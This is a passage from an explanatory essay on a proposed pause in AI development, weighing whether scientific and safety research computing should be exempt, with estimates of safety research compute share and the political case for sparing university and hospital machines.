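Buterin wanted a pause to give people time to prepare, and much of that preparation needs computers. Developing vaccines involves simulating proteins, and securing software increasingly involves AI. If a pause shut down the machines doing this work, people could make less use of the extra time.

Some scientific computing would continue without any exemption. Folding@home, which simulated coronavirus proteins on volunteers' computers during the pandemic, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues. Most research can't move to home computers as easily, because its programs need fast connections between chips or use confidential data such as medical records.

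Safety research is a particularly strong candidate because it seems to need little compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the company's own estimate for July 13 to 20. If all five frontier labs had devoted half of their 6.1 million H100e to research at the end of 2025, and 6 percent of that half to safety, the total would have been

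6.1 million × 0.5 × 0.06 = about 180,000 H100e

or 0.9 percent of the world's compute. The 6 percent describes one company in one week. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company expects its figures to change if developers coordinate to slow down. A pause meant to make AI safer ought to raise the safety share, and the allowance has room for some increase.

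Researchers need the weights of the most capable closed models to study them, but copying the weights to a university cluster would make them easier to steal. Keeping a small part of each lab's data center running, with inspectors present, would be safer, but the companies under the pause would then control the exempt chips. Some safety research also makes models more useful, so inspectors would have to judge projects as well as count chips.

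The political case for the exemption doesn't depend on how useful the research is. Shutting down a country's university and hospital computers against its will would take the kind of coercion that Buterin wanted to avoid. Universities and public laboratories had only about 1.8 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If sparing public machines persuades a country's government to join, the exemption reduces the compute left running whenever that country's other chips outnumber those the exemption spares.
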